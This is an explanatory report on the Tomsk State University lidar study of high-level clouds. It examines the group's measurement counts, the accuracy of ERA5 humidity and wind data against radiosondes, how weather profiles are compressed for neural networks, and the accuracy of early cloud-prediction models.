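The group reported about 1,500 measurement series for 2016–2020 in a 2022 preprint, but a database of 1,177 series for the same years in a 2024 paper. Both totals include series with clear skies, and the group counted another 50 series from 2021–2023 separately, so neither clear skies nor later measurements explain the difference. Most likely, the preprint total included every run, and the database left out about 300 that were unsuitable or not yet processed.

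The numbers of cloudy series are harder to reconcile. Of the 1,177 series in the database, about 316 contained high-level clouds with a usable signal, and another 172 contained clouds too faint for statistical analysis. Together these make up 41% of the series, compared with 15% in the preprint (231 of about 1,500). The whole archive from December 2009 to April 2023 has more than 3,100 series (about 800 hours), and more than 1,300 of them (roughly 42%) contain high-level clouds. The preprint's percentage is therefore the outlier, probably because its 231 series were a stricter or incomplete selection.

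The later total of 2,698 series, from the group's progress report to June 2025, is also smaller than the archive was two years earlier, so it too probably covers only a selection.

For machine learning, the number of usable matrices matters more than the number of runs. The group considered 316 series too few to train a neural network. For the simpler task of predicting cloud height, the group could add the 50 recent series and 809 from 2009–2016. When the 2024 paper appeared, the group had not yet calculated matrices for the entire archive, so the training set could grow without new measurements.

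### Gaps in the sampling

All these measurements come from one site in the south of Tomsk, half a kilometre from the river Tom, and the beam samples a single narrow column of air. The lidar can run at any time of day, but only in dry weather without low cloud or gusty wind, so the operators miss much of a cyclone. They can observe the cirrus ahead of a warm front but have to stop once lower cloud and rain arrive.

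Thick clouds limit the lidar even in good weather. At an optical thickness of 1, only about 14% of the light passes up through the cloud and back. At 3, only 0.25% does, so the lidar may miss the top of a thick ice cloud and underestimate its height.

The vertical beam detects flat-lying crystals well because they reflect its light straight back to the telescope, like mirrors. A lidar that can tilt can also check whether crystals are lying flat, because their reflection fades within a few degrees of vertical, while the echo from tumbling crystals hardly changes. The Tomsk lidar can't make this comparison because its beam is fixed.

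The group also measured more often in 2017, after it had established parallel recording, and much less often during the pandemic in 2020–2022. An apparent change in cloudiness between years could therefore be partly due to when the group took measurements.

### Adding satellite data and a second reanalysis

In their 2025 paper, Bryukhanov, Kuchinskaia and colleagues try to overcome the limits of a single site by comparing the lidar data for 2009–2024 with MODIS images, weather records and two reanalyses, ERA5 and NASA's MERRA-2. They want to determine how often high-level clouds occur and under what conditions. The paper describes the lidar archive and the distributions of cloud properties in it, and lists the data sources for predicting when such clouds form and what they are like. The group suggests using the results in short-term cloud forecasts and climate models.

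The university had tried a smaller version of this before. In *Using satellite radiometric and ground based lidar measurements for detection of cirrus clouds*, Samokhvalov, Belov and colleagues gave an example of analysing MODIS and lidar data together.

MODIS observes a strip about 2,300 km wide and maps many cloud properties in pixels of about 1 km, so it can show how far a cloud extends beyond the lidar's beam. However, it passes over Tomsk only a few times a day, and its images can't replace the lidar's polarization measurements. The images can add information about the surroundings of a specular area, but the lidar still has to identify the area.

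The second reanalysis provides a check on ERA5. Where the two disagree about the air at cloud height, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they use many of the same satellite and balloon observations. Neither reanalysis adds training examples of flat-lying crystals.

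## How reliable are the ERA5 weather data above Tomsk?

The group measures the clouds above Tomsk with a lidar but takes most of its weather data for the same heights from ERA5. It compared ERA5 with balloon soundings from the region and found that temperature and wind speed agreed well, but humidity, which determines whether ice crystals grow or evaporate, agreed poorly. Part of that disagreement may come from the balloon measurements or from the comparison itself.

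### Why the group needs a reanalysis

The stations at Novosibirsk and Kolpashevo, both more than 200 km from Tomsk, launch weather balloons at 7:00 and 19:00 Tomsk time, so a lidar measurement at 13:00 is six hours from either launch. In a wind of 25 metres per second, air travels 540 km in six hours, so the balloon and the lidar can sample quite different air. The group used to choose a station and a launch for each cloud. The two stations usually agree at cloud heights, but sometimes they differ or one has no data. For the Boeing contrail of 6 February 2023, described in *Comparison of the Contrail Drift Parameters*, only Novosibirsk had a sounding.

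ERA5 avoids that choice because it has a profile for Tomsk every hour. When ECMWF corrects its forecast with an observation, the size of the correction depends on the expected error of each. For a single temperature, the rule is

x = x_f + K (y − x_f), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

where x_f is the forecast, y is the observation, and σ_f and σ_o are their expected errors. Suppose the forecast is −52 °C with an expected error of 1 °C, and a balloon measures −50 °C with an expected error of 0.5 °C. K is then 0.8, and the corrected value is −50.4 °C. ECMWF's program does this for observations from the whole world over 12 hours at once, so a reading at Novosibirsk also adjusts the values around it. The next forecast starts from the corrected atmosphere.

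Without balloon measurements at Tomsk, the ERA5 profile there depends on satellites, aircraft and information the forecast carries over from neighbouring stations. ERA5 provides hourly values, but many of them are based on few or no nearby measurements.

Other reanalyses have the same weakness. According to *Radiosonde-constrained reconstructions reveal a weakening Northern Hadley circulation* (2025), ERA5 has the finest grid of the reanalyses compared, with 137 levels, and uses the most observations. MERRA-2, the second reanalysis in the Tomsk group's 2025 paper, has a 50 km grid with 72 levels and is significantly too warm in the middle and upper troposphere. It is therefore a poor basis for judging which is right when it disagrees with ERA5 about the temperature at cloud height.

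### The comparison with balloons

Penzin, Bryukhanov and colleagues (2022) made a first comparison in a short conference paper, *Verification of ERA5 reanalysis data for the interpretation of lidar investigation*. The 2022 preprint by Bryukhanov, Penzin and colleagues reports a fuller test, using both daily launches at five stations within 500 km of Tomsk from 2016 to 2020. That would make 18,270 soundings if none were missing.

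The researchers compared ERA5 values with balloon readings at pressures from 1000 to 50 hPa, or from the ground to about 20 km. They matched each ERA5 value to the balloon reading at the nearest pressure and dropped pairs more than 7.5 hPa apart. At 300 hPa, about 9 km up, 7.5 hPa corresponds to roughly 165 metres of height. The temperature can change by 1 °C over that distance, so loose matching may have added a little to the errors.

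For N pairs of balloon values Bᵢ and ERA5 values Eᵢ, the group calculated the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the bias and the correlation r:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (Bᵢ − Eᵢ)² ]

bias = (1/N) Σ (Bᵢ − Eᵢ)

r = Σ (Bᵢ − B̄)(Eᵢ − Ē) / √[ Σ (Bᵢ − B̄)² · Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)² ]

B̄ and Ē are the averages of B and E. The RMSE squares the errors, so a few large ones can dominate it. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sources rise and fall together, even if one is always higher.

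Kuchinskaya, Bryukhanov and colleagues published a revised version, *ERA5 reanalysis for the data interpretation on polarization laser sensing*, in *Remote Sensing* in 2023. The table compares the preprint's results at cloud heights (450 to 200 hPa, or about 6 to 12 km) with those in the published paper's abstract.

| Quantity | RMSE, preprint | Correlation, preprint | Published abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
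| Temperature | 1.4–2.1 °C | close to 1 | RMSE 0.8–2.8 °C over all heights, correlation about 1 |
| Wind speed | 2–2.5 m/s | about 0.95 | "promising" |
| Wind direction | 35–50° | 0.74–0.86 | "promising" |
| Relative humidity | up to about 40 percentage points | 0.75 at 450 hPa, 0.15 at 200 hPa | RMSE 25–40 points, correlation below 0.7 |
| Specific humidity | 0.2–2.4 g/kg | about 0 or negative | RMSE 0.2–1.2 g/kg, correlation about 0 |

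The published humidity figures replace those in the preprint, but in both versions the group accepted the temperature data and found the humidity data unsatisfactory.

ERA5 wind speeds are accurate enough for most of the group's purposes. An error of 2.5 m/s in a 25 m/s wind changes the estimated length of a specular cloud area by 10%, which is less than the uncertainty from not knowing where the beam crosses the area.

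The high correlation for temperature does not rule out errors large enough to matter for ice clouds. Temperatures at a given height vary so much over a year that two sources can differ by 2 °C and still correlate almost perfectly. At −50 °C, a temperature error of 2.1 °C can make exactly saturated air appear to have a relative humidity over ice of almost 130%, or about 77% if the error is in the other direction.

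The test also probably understates ERA5's errors above the lidar. ERA5 uses radiosondes as input, so the group most likely compared it with measurements already used to produce it, at the places and times where those measurements improve it most. Errors may be larger at Tomsk at midday, far from any launch. The group argued that its results hold for all of Western Siberia, but confirming this would require soundings that ECMWF had not used.

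### A humidity error larger than the humidity

Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. When the air is saturated, it is approximately

q = 0.622 e / p

where p is the air pressure and e is the saturation vapour pressure. At −50 °C, e is about 0.064 hPa over liquid water and 0.039 hPa over ice. At a pressure of 300 hPa, the air can therefore hold about 0.13 g/kg before it is saturated with respect to liquid water, or 0.08 g/kg with respect to ice. The preprint's largest error, 2.4 g/kg, is 18 times the higher of these limits. The published maximum of 1.2 g/kg is still nine times as high.

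Air in the lower part of the range is warmer and can hold more vapour. At 450 hPa and −25 °C the limit is about 1.1 g/kg, and on summer days it can be twice that. But from 800 to 450 hPa, where there is much more vapour, the preprint's error was only 0.3 to 0.7 g/kg. The error grew with height, whereas a real error in specific humidity should shrink as the vapour decreases.

The relative humidity results support the same conclusion. An error of 40 percentage points at 300 hPa and −50 °C amounts to only about 0.05 g/kg of water vapour.

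Together these figures suggest a fault in the data, such as a misread column or a code for missing values treated as a measurement. If only one reading in a thousand were wrong by 40 g/kg, the RMSE would be almost 1.3 g/kg, while the bias would be only 0.04 g/kg and the correlation would fall sharply. Kuchinskaya and colleagues report this pattern, with a bias of about zero and no correlation. This explanation is an inference, and they may have removed some of the bad entries between versions, since the maximum fell by half. Until someone recalculates it, the specific humidity result is weak evidence about ERA5's reliability.

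### Wind directions on either side of north

The wind-direction error may also be partly an artefact. Directions run from 0° to 360°, so winds from 359° and 1° differ by 2°, but simple subtraction gives 358°. Bryukhanov and colleagues used the same difference formula for every quantity and mention no correction for this. If 1% of the pairs fell on opposite sides of north and counted as errors of 350°, they alone would produce an RMSE of 35°, the low end of the range in the preprint. If 2% did, the RMSE would be almost 50°, the high end.

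The other results fit this explanation. The average difference in direction was only 0 to 3°, as expected if false errors of +350° and −350° cancelled out, and at cloud heights most of the individual differences were within about 20°. A real error of 40° is also hard to believe given the wind speeds. In a wind of 25 metres per second, ERA5 would have to get the sideways part of the wind wrong by about 16 metres per second while getting the speed right to within 2.5. If the sideways error were also 2.5 metres per second, the direction would be off by only 6°. The true RMSE is probably higher than 6°, because direction errors are larger in light winds.

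In the contrail case, the wind was from 200° at 10 metres per second in the Novosibirsk sounding and from 212° at 8 metres per second in ERA5. The 12° difference in direction amounts to about 2 metres per second sideways, similar to the difference in speed. This is only one case, and the profiles were for different places and five hours apart.

The group's later descriptions don't settle the matter. Kuchinskaya and colleagues call both wind speed and direction promising in their abstract, but give no error in degrees. *Optical and geometrical characteristics of high-level clouds*, the group's 2024 survey of its lidar data, accepts wind direction and says wind speed may need checking against balloons. The preprint had this the other way round. The group may have corrected the direction calculation before publication, or the survey may have swapped the two.

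### Why the relative humidity values disagree

Radiosondes normally report relative humidity with respect to liquid water, whereas ECMWF's standard ERA5 files give it with respect to ice below −23 °C. For the same amount of vapour at −50 °C, a radiosonde reading of 40% therefore corresponds to about 65% in ERA5. This 25-point difference equals the largest humidity bias in the preprint, at 300 hPa. Bryukhanov and colleagues do not mention converting between the two definitions.

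The two definitions may explain the humidity bias, but that depends on the bias's direction, which is unclear. By the group's formula, a positive bias means that ERA5's values are lower than the balloons', and the preprint describes ERA5 as too dry above 6 km. But the temperature bias is also positive, and the preprint says ERA5 is usually too warm, which would mean that a positive bias indicates higher ERA5 values. If ERA5 was the moister source, the two definitions could account for most of the humidity bias. If it was the drier one and the group did not convert the values, the true gap is wider than reported.

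Correcting the bias would leave most of the error. Scatter is the variation that remains after subtracting the average difference, and the squared RMSE is the squared bias plus the squared scatter. With the highest published values, an RMSE of 40 points and a bias of 22, the scatter is still 33 points. The definitions also cannot explain a correlation of 0.15 at 200 hPa, because the conversion only multiplies each value by a factor that depends on temperature.

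Slow humidity sensors might explain some of the difference between ERA5 and the balloon readings. The sensors respond more slowly in extreme cold, when little vapour reaches them. If a sensor took a minute to register most of a change (an illustrative figure), a balloon rising at 5 metres per second would climb 300 metres in that time. When the balloon rises out of a cloud or the troposphere into much drier air, a slow sensor still reads too moist, so ERA5 would look too dry even if it were right. In a thin moist layer the error could go the other way, because the balloon might leave before the sensor caught up.

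*The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons* (2026), which cites the Tomsk test, also cites a 2004 method for correcting this delay in one manufacturer's radiosondes and a 2022 study of ERA5's moist bias in the lower stratosphere. The Tomsk group doesn't mention correcting for the delay. Over Siberia the stratosphere often begins at around 10 km, so both the radiosondes and ERA5 are doubtful near the top of the group's height range, and a low correlation between them doesn't show which is worse. A few launches from Tomsk with a frost-point hygrometer, which measures the temperature at which frost forms on a cooled mirror, would help to determine this.

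### Tests against aircraft and observed clouds

Humidity sensors on airliners make it possible to check ERA5 without relying on balloons. Hildebrandt and Yin (2026), in *Variability of ice supersaturated regions at flight altitudes*, used such measurements from 2011 to 2022 to evaluate where ERA5 has air supersaturated with respect to ice. They note that weather models and reanalyses often underestimate this supersaturation or leave it out. Wang, Bugliaro and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for improvement of upper-tropospheric relative humidity in ERA5*, likewise describe the water vapour in current weather models as highly uncertain at these heights. Errors in the balloon measurements are therefore unlikely to explain the whole disagreement near Tomsk.

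ERA5 can still be useful for detecting high clouds. *Water vapor transport observed at a coastal Mediterranean site* compares it with ground-based cloud observations from the summer of 2021. ERA5 showed 100 of the 122 observed cold clouds, or 82%, and 15 that the observers didn't find. It showed 91% of the warm, lower clouds, but more than half of its warm clouds were false alarms. The cold-cloud results may make ERA5 look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers used ERA5 itself to classify clouds when observations were missing. The results also come from one season in a much warmer place than Siberia, and detecting a cloud is easier than getting its height or ice content right.

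ERA5's cloud heights can be badly wrong. Zhao, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Machine Learning Reveals Hidden Bias in ERA5 Cloud Heights*, found that ERA5 placed cloud bases up to 5.20 km too low in the south of the Tibetan Plateau. They first used three years of ground-based lidar measurements to adjust the cloud-base calculation, which reduced the average error at the lidar site from 1.8 to 0.1 km. But across the region, the correlation with satellite lidar measurements rose only from 0.25 to 0.40. They then trained a program on 106,718 satellite observations, combining the adjusted heights with vertical weather profiles and information about the surface.

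This second step reduced the average error in the south from 5.20 to 0.11 km, but the RMSE on test data was still 1.87 km. The program removed the consistent part of the error but left a lot of scatter. The figures for Tibet don't apply to Tomsk, since the plateau's terrain is much harder for a model with a 31 km grid to represent, and the cloud bases there include those of low clouds. The study still suggests that a correction fitted at one lidar site may not work well elsewhere.

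### What a cloud model can learn from these data

The group still used ERA5 humidity data in its 2024 paper on neural networks, despite its own negative assessment of the data. The inputs are ERA5 profiles of temperature, wind speed, wind direction, relative humidity and absolute humidity (the mass of water vapour in a cubic metre of air). Both humidity profiles depend on the amount of vapour, so an error in that amount affects two of the five inputs.

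A consistent error does little harm. If ERA5 were always 20 percentage points too dry, a program could learn that clouds form at the lower values. Different definitions of relative humidity wouldn't matter much either, as long as the program always used ERA5, because the program also has the temperature. Scatter is more damaging because the same ERA5 value can then represent moist air on one day and dry air on another. In a simple linear model, an input that correlates with the true humidity at 0.7 can explain at most 0.7², or about half, of what the true humidity would explain. More lidar measurements would make the estimate of that weakened relationship more precise, but they wouldn't recover the missing half. The real loss could be smaller, because the balloon measurements also contain errors and ERA5 may follow the actual humidity more closely than it follows them.

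Errors in the ERA5 data should affect cloud height least, because the tops of many high-level clouds lie near the upper boundary of the troposphere, which a program can find from the temperature profile. This may partly explain why height was one of the few properties for which the group found a usable dependence on the weather. A cloud's ice content and crystal size depend more directly on how much vapour was available.

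However, part of the error may be predictable. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to correct ECMWF's relative humidity over ice, using temperature, winds and other model variables and their changes over time. The Tomsk group could test a similar correction without launching weather balloons, by checking whether the corrected humidity predicts lidar measurements outside the training set better than the original ERA5 values do.

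## How are fifteen years of weather data compressed for a neural network?

The network that links weather to clouds has only a few hundred examples to learn from, so it can handle only a few numbers per example. The group describes each hour of ERA5 weather above Tomsk with 155 numbers, five quantities at each of 31 heights, and many of these numbers are almost the same as their neighbours. The group therefore replaces each profile with an embedding, a shorter list of numbers from which a program can rebuild the profile approximately. Kuchinskaia, Penzin and colleagues tested two ways of compressing the profiles in their 2024 paper on neural networks in the journal *Applied Sciences*. Students searched for better ones in the 2026 competition.

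### Why raw profiles overwhelm a small network

The September announcement says that training directly on raw weather data was ineffective, and the 2024 paper helps explain why. Kuchinskaia and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that a network should have fewer adjustable parameters than training examples, because a network with too many parameters can memorise the examples, including their noise.

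To predict the height of a cloud's centre, they used a network with one hidden layer of 15 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. An output neuron then combines the 15 results into a height. With n inputs, the number of parameters is

P = 15 (n + 1) + 16

The first term counts the parameters of the hidden neurons, each of which has n weights and a constant. The 16 is the output neuron's 15 weights plus its constant. The paper gives a total of 316 parameters, so n, the number of inputs, is 19. Using the 155 raw values as inputs would have required 2,356 parameters, about three times the 779 cloud observations available. The group trained on three quarters of the observations at a time, about 584, so a network with 316 parameters stayed within the rule.

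The rule is even harder to satisfy for the elements of the backscattering phase matrix. The group had 312 usable measurements and trained on half of them, 156, at a time. Its network for this task had 19 inputs and five hidden neurons, for a total of 106 parameters. With raw profiles as input, a network with just one hidden neuron would have 158 parameters, more than the number of training measurements.

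Still, this is only a rule of thumb. Researchers often train networks with far more parameters than examples, and limit memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping the training early. When Kuchinskaia and colleagues added hidden neurons to the height network, it soon began to memorise and its error rose, which is some evidence for their caution. But they report no run on uncompressed profiles, so they explain why raw data should do worse without measuring how much worse. A random forest would have made the comparison easy, because it copes better with many inputs. They call such a comparison interesting but give random-forest results only for compressed data.

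### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, a linear method, works because values at nearby heights tend to rise and fall together. Users usually standardize the data first by subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average.

Suppose there are only two heights, and their standardized temperatures z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.9. The method finds the combination that varies most, which in this case is the sum, and then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with it, which is the difference:

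c₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

c₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The variance (the standard deviation squared) is 1.9 for c₁ and 0.1 for c₂, so c₁ accounts for 95% of the variation. Keeping c₁ alone halves the data. If the true values are 1.2 and 0.8, c₁ is 1.41, and the profile rebuilt from it has 1.0 at both heights. The rebuilt profile keeps the overall warmth of the air but loses the difference between the two heights.

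With 31 heights, the method finds 31 combinations. Each corresponds to a fixed profile shape vₖ, and the method ranks them by their variance λₖ. An embedding of length K keeps the first K:

cₖ = vₖ · z

ẑ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_K v_K

Here z is the standardized profile and ẑ is the rebuilt one. The average squared error, summed over all heights, equals the total variance of the discarded combinations. Three shapes might be enough for temperature because its profile is smooth. One could represent air that is warm or cold throughout, another how steeply temperature falls with height, and a third the height at which it stops falling.

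### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow layer. In its simplest form it computes

c = tanh(W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂c + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and c is the embedding. Training starts with random weights. The program compares each output with its input, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference, and repeats this many times.

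The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. It turns 0.5 into 0.46 and 3 into 0.995. With raw data, humidities of 60% and 80% could both come out as almost exactly 1, and the neuron would barely respond to the difference. Kuchinskaia and colleagues standardized their inputs to prevent this. They left the output layer linear so that it could produce values of any size.

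The simplest autoencoder for a three-number temperature embedding has 220 parameters, and the group had more than 80,000 weather profiles, enough to train it. The lidar measurements are used only afterwards, when a second network learns to predict clouds from the embedding.

However, an autoencoder this simple could not do better than principal component analysis. Its output is a weighted sum of three fixed shapes, and principal component analysis already finds the three that give the smallest squared error on the standardized data. To do better, an autoencoder needs more layers after the narrow one, so that the shapes can change with the weather. Kuchinskaia and colleagues don't list their layers, but their autoencoder probably had such layers, since it clearly beat the linear method on temperature.

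### The compression experiment

The group extracted 124,512 hourly profiles for the lidar's location from ERA5. These cover 14.2 years, so the data for "2009 to 2023" probably stop in spring 2023. The researchers interpolated each profile from ERA5's pressure levels to the same 31 heights and set aside a random 33% of the profiles for testing. They then lengthened each embedding until adding more numbers barely reduced the error.

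The paper's table of errors contains several mistakes. The units for relative humidity (kilograms per kilogram) and absolute humidity (per cent) are swapped, and wind speed is in units of acceleration. The values are also described as root-mean-square deviations, but the formula in the text, which squares the differences, has no square root.

The humidity values suggest that the formula is right and the description wrong. Always guessing the average would give a root-mean-square error of at most 50 points for a quantity between 0 and 100%. The printed value for relative humidity is 60.7, so if it were a root-mean-square error, compression to six numbers would be less accurate than guessing the average. The value for absolute humidity, 0.57 × 10⁻⁷ kg/kg, would be implausibly small for compression to three numbers, since it is less than a thousandth of the vapour in saturated air at 300 hPa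 and −50 °C. Both values are reasonable as squared errors, so the table below also gives their square roots.

| Quantity | Numbers in embedding | Printed value, PCA / autoencoder | Square root, PCA / autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 3 | 2.36 / 1.66 | 1.5 / 1.3 °C |
| Relative humidity | 6 | 60.7 / 42.54 | 7.8 / 6.5 percentage points |
| Absolute humidity | 3 | 0.57 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.51 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.24 / 0.23 g/kg |
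| Wind speed | 5 | 1.61 / 1.58 | 1.27 / 1.26 m/s |

PCA stands for principal component analysis. Relative humidity needs the longest embedding, probably because moist and dry layers can alternate with height, while temperature changes smoothly. The autoencoder reduced the error by about a sixth for temperature and relative humidity, but hardly at all for wind speed.

These four embeddings add up to 17 numbers, but the height network must have had 19 inputs. The other two inputs presumably describe wind direction, the fifth quantity, for which the paper gives neither an embedding length nor an error. Altogether, the group compressed 155 values to 19, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

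For relative humidity, the compression error is small compared with the 25 to 40 points by which ERA5 and the balloon measurements differ. If the two errors are independent, compression raises a 25-point error to only about 26 points. Compression matters more for temperature, where its error of 1.3 °C is well within the range of differences between ERA5 and the balloon measurements and is large enough to distort the relative humidity over ice.

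The random split probably makes the test slightly too easy. Weather changes little in an hour, and with a third of the hours set aside at random, about 89% of the test profiles have at least one adjacent hour in the training data. This hardly matters for principal component analysis, which has little capacity to memorise, but it may make a larger autoencoder seem more accurate than it is. Setting aside whole years would make the test fairer.

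### Why an accurate copy may not help with clouds

Both methods are trained to reproduce the whole profile, without regard to which parts matter for clouds. Suppose a thin layer has a relative humidity of 110%, where ice crystals can grow, and the rebuilt profile smooths it down to 80%. If the layer covers one of the 31 heights and the rest of the profile is perfect, the root-mean-square error is 30/√31, or 5.4 percentage points. That is lower than the autoencoder's average of 6.5, even though the rebuilt layer is too dry for ice to grow.

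Absolute humidity poses a further problem because most water vapour is near the ground. Suppose the rebuilt profile is wrong by 0.5 g/kg near the ground and by 0.03 g/kg at 10 km (illustrative figures). The second error may be a large part of all the vapour at that height, yet its square is less than half a per cent of the first error's square. A program that minimises the total squared error would therefore do little to correct errors where cirrus forms. Standardising each height separately gives all heights equal weight and largely solves this, but the paper doesn't specify whether the group did that or standardised each quantity as a whole. It also doesn't break the errors down by height. The average error of 0.23 g/kg is nearly three times the amount of vapour that air at 300 hPa and −50 °C can hold before it is saturated with respect to ice, though most of that error is probably lower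 down.

In the group's results, reproducing the weather more accurately did not reliably improve predictions. The autoencoder reproduced the weather better, but predictions based on it were worse for cloud height in seven of eight comparisons and better for the matrix element m44 in all four. Kuchinskaia and colleagues concluded that the choice of compression method makes no difference. That is a fair overall conclusion from so few measurements, but the m44 results suggest that the best embedding may depend on what it is used to predict. In its report on the 2023–24 grant year, Tomsk State University similarly suggested treating m22, m33 and m44 as three separate problems, each with its own transformation of the inputs and its own model.

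The 2024 method also compressed each quantity separately, so an embedding for temperature contains nothing about humidity. Temperature and relative humidity almost entirely determine absolute humidity, so its three numbers largely repeat what the other nine contain. A joint embedding could remove this repetition and use the space for detail. It would also better match the announcement, which gave the links between these quantities as the reason for compressing the data.

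### What a single profile leaves out

A single hour's profile doesn't show whether the air is rising or sinking. Two hours with identical profiles have the same embedding, even if a cloud is forming in one and evaporating in the other. Air that rises at 5 centimetres per second climbs 180 metres in an hour and cools by about 1.8 °C. At −50 °C, this raises its relative humidity over ice from 100% to about 120%.

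Differences between neighbouring places also affect the air above the lidar. If the air gets colder by 1 °C per 100 km upwind, a wind of 25 metres per second cools the air there by 0.9 °C an hour. Capturing this requires profiles from several grid cells, not just one above Tomsk. Kuchinskaia and colleagues planned to add changes over time, horizontal gradients and human influences to their inputs. Bryukhanov, Kuchinskaia and colleagues announced a similar plan in their 2024 survey of the lidar data.

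Adding one earlier hour to the existing embeddings would double the inputs of the height network from 19 to 38 and raise its parameters to 601, just above the 584 observations available for training. The group's rule would not allow raw data as input. A block of three by three grid cells over six hours contains 8,370 values, for which the same small network would need more than 125,000 parameters.

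An embedding of the whole block could help, because the air at one hour and place is closely related to the air an hour later or 31 km away. An autoencoder could learn to compress such blocks from ERA5 alone, with no lidar measurements, and the cloud network would still receive only a few inputs. Those inputs might not include the rate at which air is rising, because large, slow weather patterns account for most of the variation in a block and vertical motion accounts for very little.

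Satellite images could also describe the area around the lidar, but the group's processing may discard much of that information. In his March 2026 talk, Pustovalov showed how a program extracts the values of MODIS's 36 spectral channels over Tomsk from files that average about 120 megabytes each. If the program keeps only the pixel above the lidar, it discards almost all information about the shape and extent of the cloud field.

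### The 2026 student competition

Participants in the student competition seem to have worked on this larger problem, which goes beyond the single profiles of the 2024 paper. According to Татар-информ, they tried different ways to compress large sets of data that vary in space and time, and to find hidden patterns in atmospheric processes.

Penzin, the organiser, said the format let the team quickly test dozens of deep neural networks and see how students handle real applied problems. The winner, Roman Ostanin, was a second-year master's student at the university's Institute of Applied Mathematics and Computer Science.

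The university appears not to have published the competition data, the scoring rule or the winning design. The length of Ostanin's embeddings and their reconstruction error are also unknown. Чурилова reports that his network was the most accurate but doesn't say at what task. If the organisers scored the entries on how well they reproduced the weather, the result may have little bearing on cloud prediction. If they scored them on cloud predictions, the winner probably owes part of its lead to luck, because dozens of networks were compared on a small number of lidar measurements. Testing the winner again on measurements that weren't used in the contest would address this.

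The work on new embeddings probably began after mid-2025, since Tomsk State University's progress report to June 2025 doesn't mention them. The report describes the preparations: Python programs that calculate averages and standard deviations, a compact SQLite database, and automatic downloads of satellite data for the times of the lidar measurements.

### Other embeddings of weather data

Compressing ERA5 before using it is common practice, and other researchers have gone further than the 2024 Tomsk paper. *Contrastive Learning Boosts Deterministic and Generative Models for Weather Data* (Bailey, 2026) studies contrastive learning as an alternative to autoencoders. In this approach, a network learns to give similar embeddings to related samples, such as two versions of the same weather situation, and different embeddings to unrelated ones. Because the network doesn't have to reproduce every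 value, its small embeddings are less likely to be filled with detail that happens to vary a lot. Bailey recommends the approach for tasks with few labelled examples, and the Tomsk lidar data has few. He also notes that earlier research on ERA5 had seldom compared it with autoencoders. The Tomsk group's results would depend heavily on which samples it treated as related, because a network that learns to give adjacent hours similar embeddings may discard the changes that the group wants to add.

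Kuzhamuratov, Zhirnov and colleagues (2026) use compressed data to make forecasts. Their model, Marchuk, takes the current day's global weather maps and predicts the following days one after another, up to 30 days ahead. It does this in a learned latent space, working with embeddings of the maps rather than the maps themselves. The researchers found that letting the model look further back in time improved it. Marchuk shows that embeddings can hold enough information for forecasting, but it relies on a second model trained specifically to step forward in time, which the Tomsk announcement doesn't mention.

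Compression ratios such as Tomsk's 8 to 1 aren't a fair way to compare these systems. A global map contains many similar neighbouring columns of air, so it can be compressed much more than a single column for the same error. It would be better to give the same cloud network each kind of embedding in turn and measure its error on new lidar data.

Even a large model's embeddings can represent rare events poorly. *Latent Representations of Land-Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder* (2026) examines the embeddings inside Aurora, Microsoft's weather model. The embeddings separate land from sea well, with most errors along coastlines. They also distinguish moderate from severe temperature extremes, but a test based on them detects a smaller share of the rarest extremes. Cirrus poses similar difficulties, because the humid layers that produce it can be thin and have sharp edges.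 Droplet freezing also requires unusually high humidity, so an embedding that handles ordinary weather could still fail in those conditions.

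## How accurately can the published models predict clouds from weather data?

The Tomsk group's published models can often predict from weather data whether high-level clouds are present, and they predict the height of a cloud's centre with a typical error of about 1.1 km. They are much less accurate for the backscattering phase matrix, which depends on how the ice crystals are oriented. The height and matrix figures come from 2024 prototypes that predate the student competition, so they don't measure the accuracy of the method announced in September 2026. The group published no simple baseline for these figures, such as the error from always guessing the average, so even the height result is hard to judge.

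### Detecting high-level clouds

In their 2024 paper on neural networks, Kuchinskaia and colleagues aimed to estimate the probability of high-level clouds, their height and boundaries, and their matrix. They report results for all but the probability, which Penzin and colleagues addressed in a separate study. The research site Synapse summarises that study without giving its date. Penzin and colleagues used weather variables as inputs, but trained their model on human weather observers' records rather than lidar data.

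Records from human observers help with the shortage of lidar data. A weather station that reports every three hours makes about 2,900 observations a year, including on wet and windy days when the lidar can't run. But an observer can't see cirrus through a layer of low cloud and may miss thin cirrus at night. Penzin and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of record and found the thresholds of total cloud cover at which the two agree.

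The most robust of their models was XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another. Unlike the independent trees of a random forest, each new tree tries to correct the errors that remain. After m trees, the score for a case with inputs x is

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η h_m(x)

where h_m is the newest tree and η is a small number that limits its influence. For a yes-or-no question, the program converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)). Each tree sorts the cases into groups, called leaves, and adds the same value to the score of every case in a leaf:

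w = Σ(y − p) / (Σ p(1 − p) + λ)

Here y is 1 if the observer recorded a high cloud and 0 if not, and λ is a penalty that keeps leaves with few cases from having large effects. Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.5 for every case, and the first tree puts ten cases in one leaf, eight of them with high cloud. With λ = 1, w is 3 / 3.5, or 0.86. With η = 0.3, the score for those ten cases rises by 0.26, and their probability goes from 0.50 to 0.56. Hundreds of these steps can model a complicated relationship, and the penalty and the small step size both limit memorisation.

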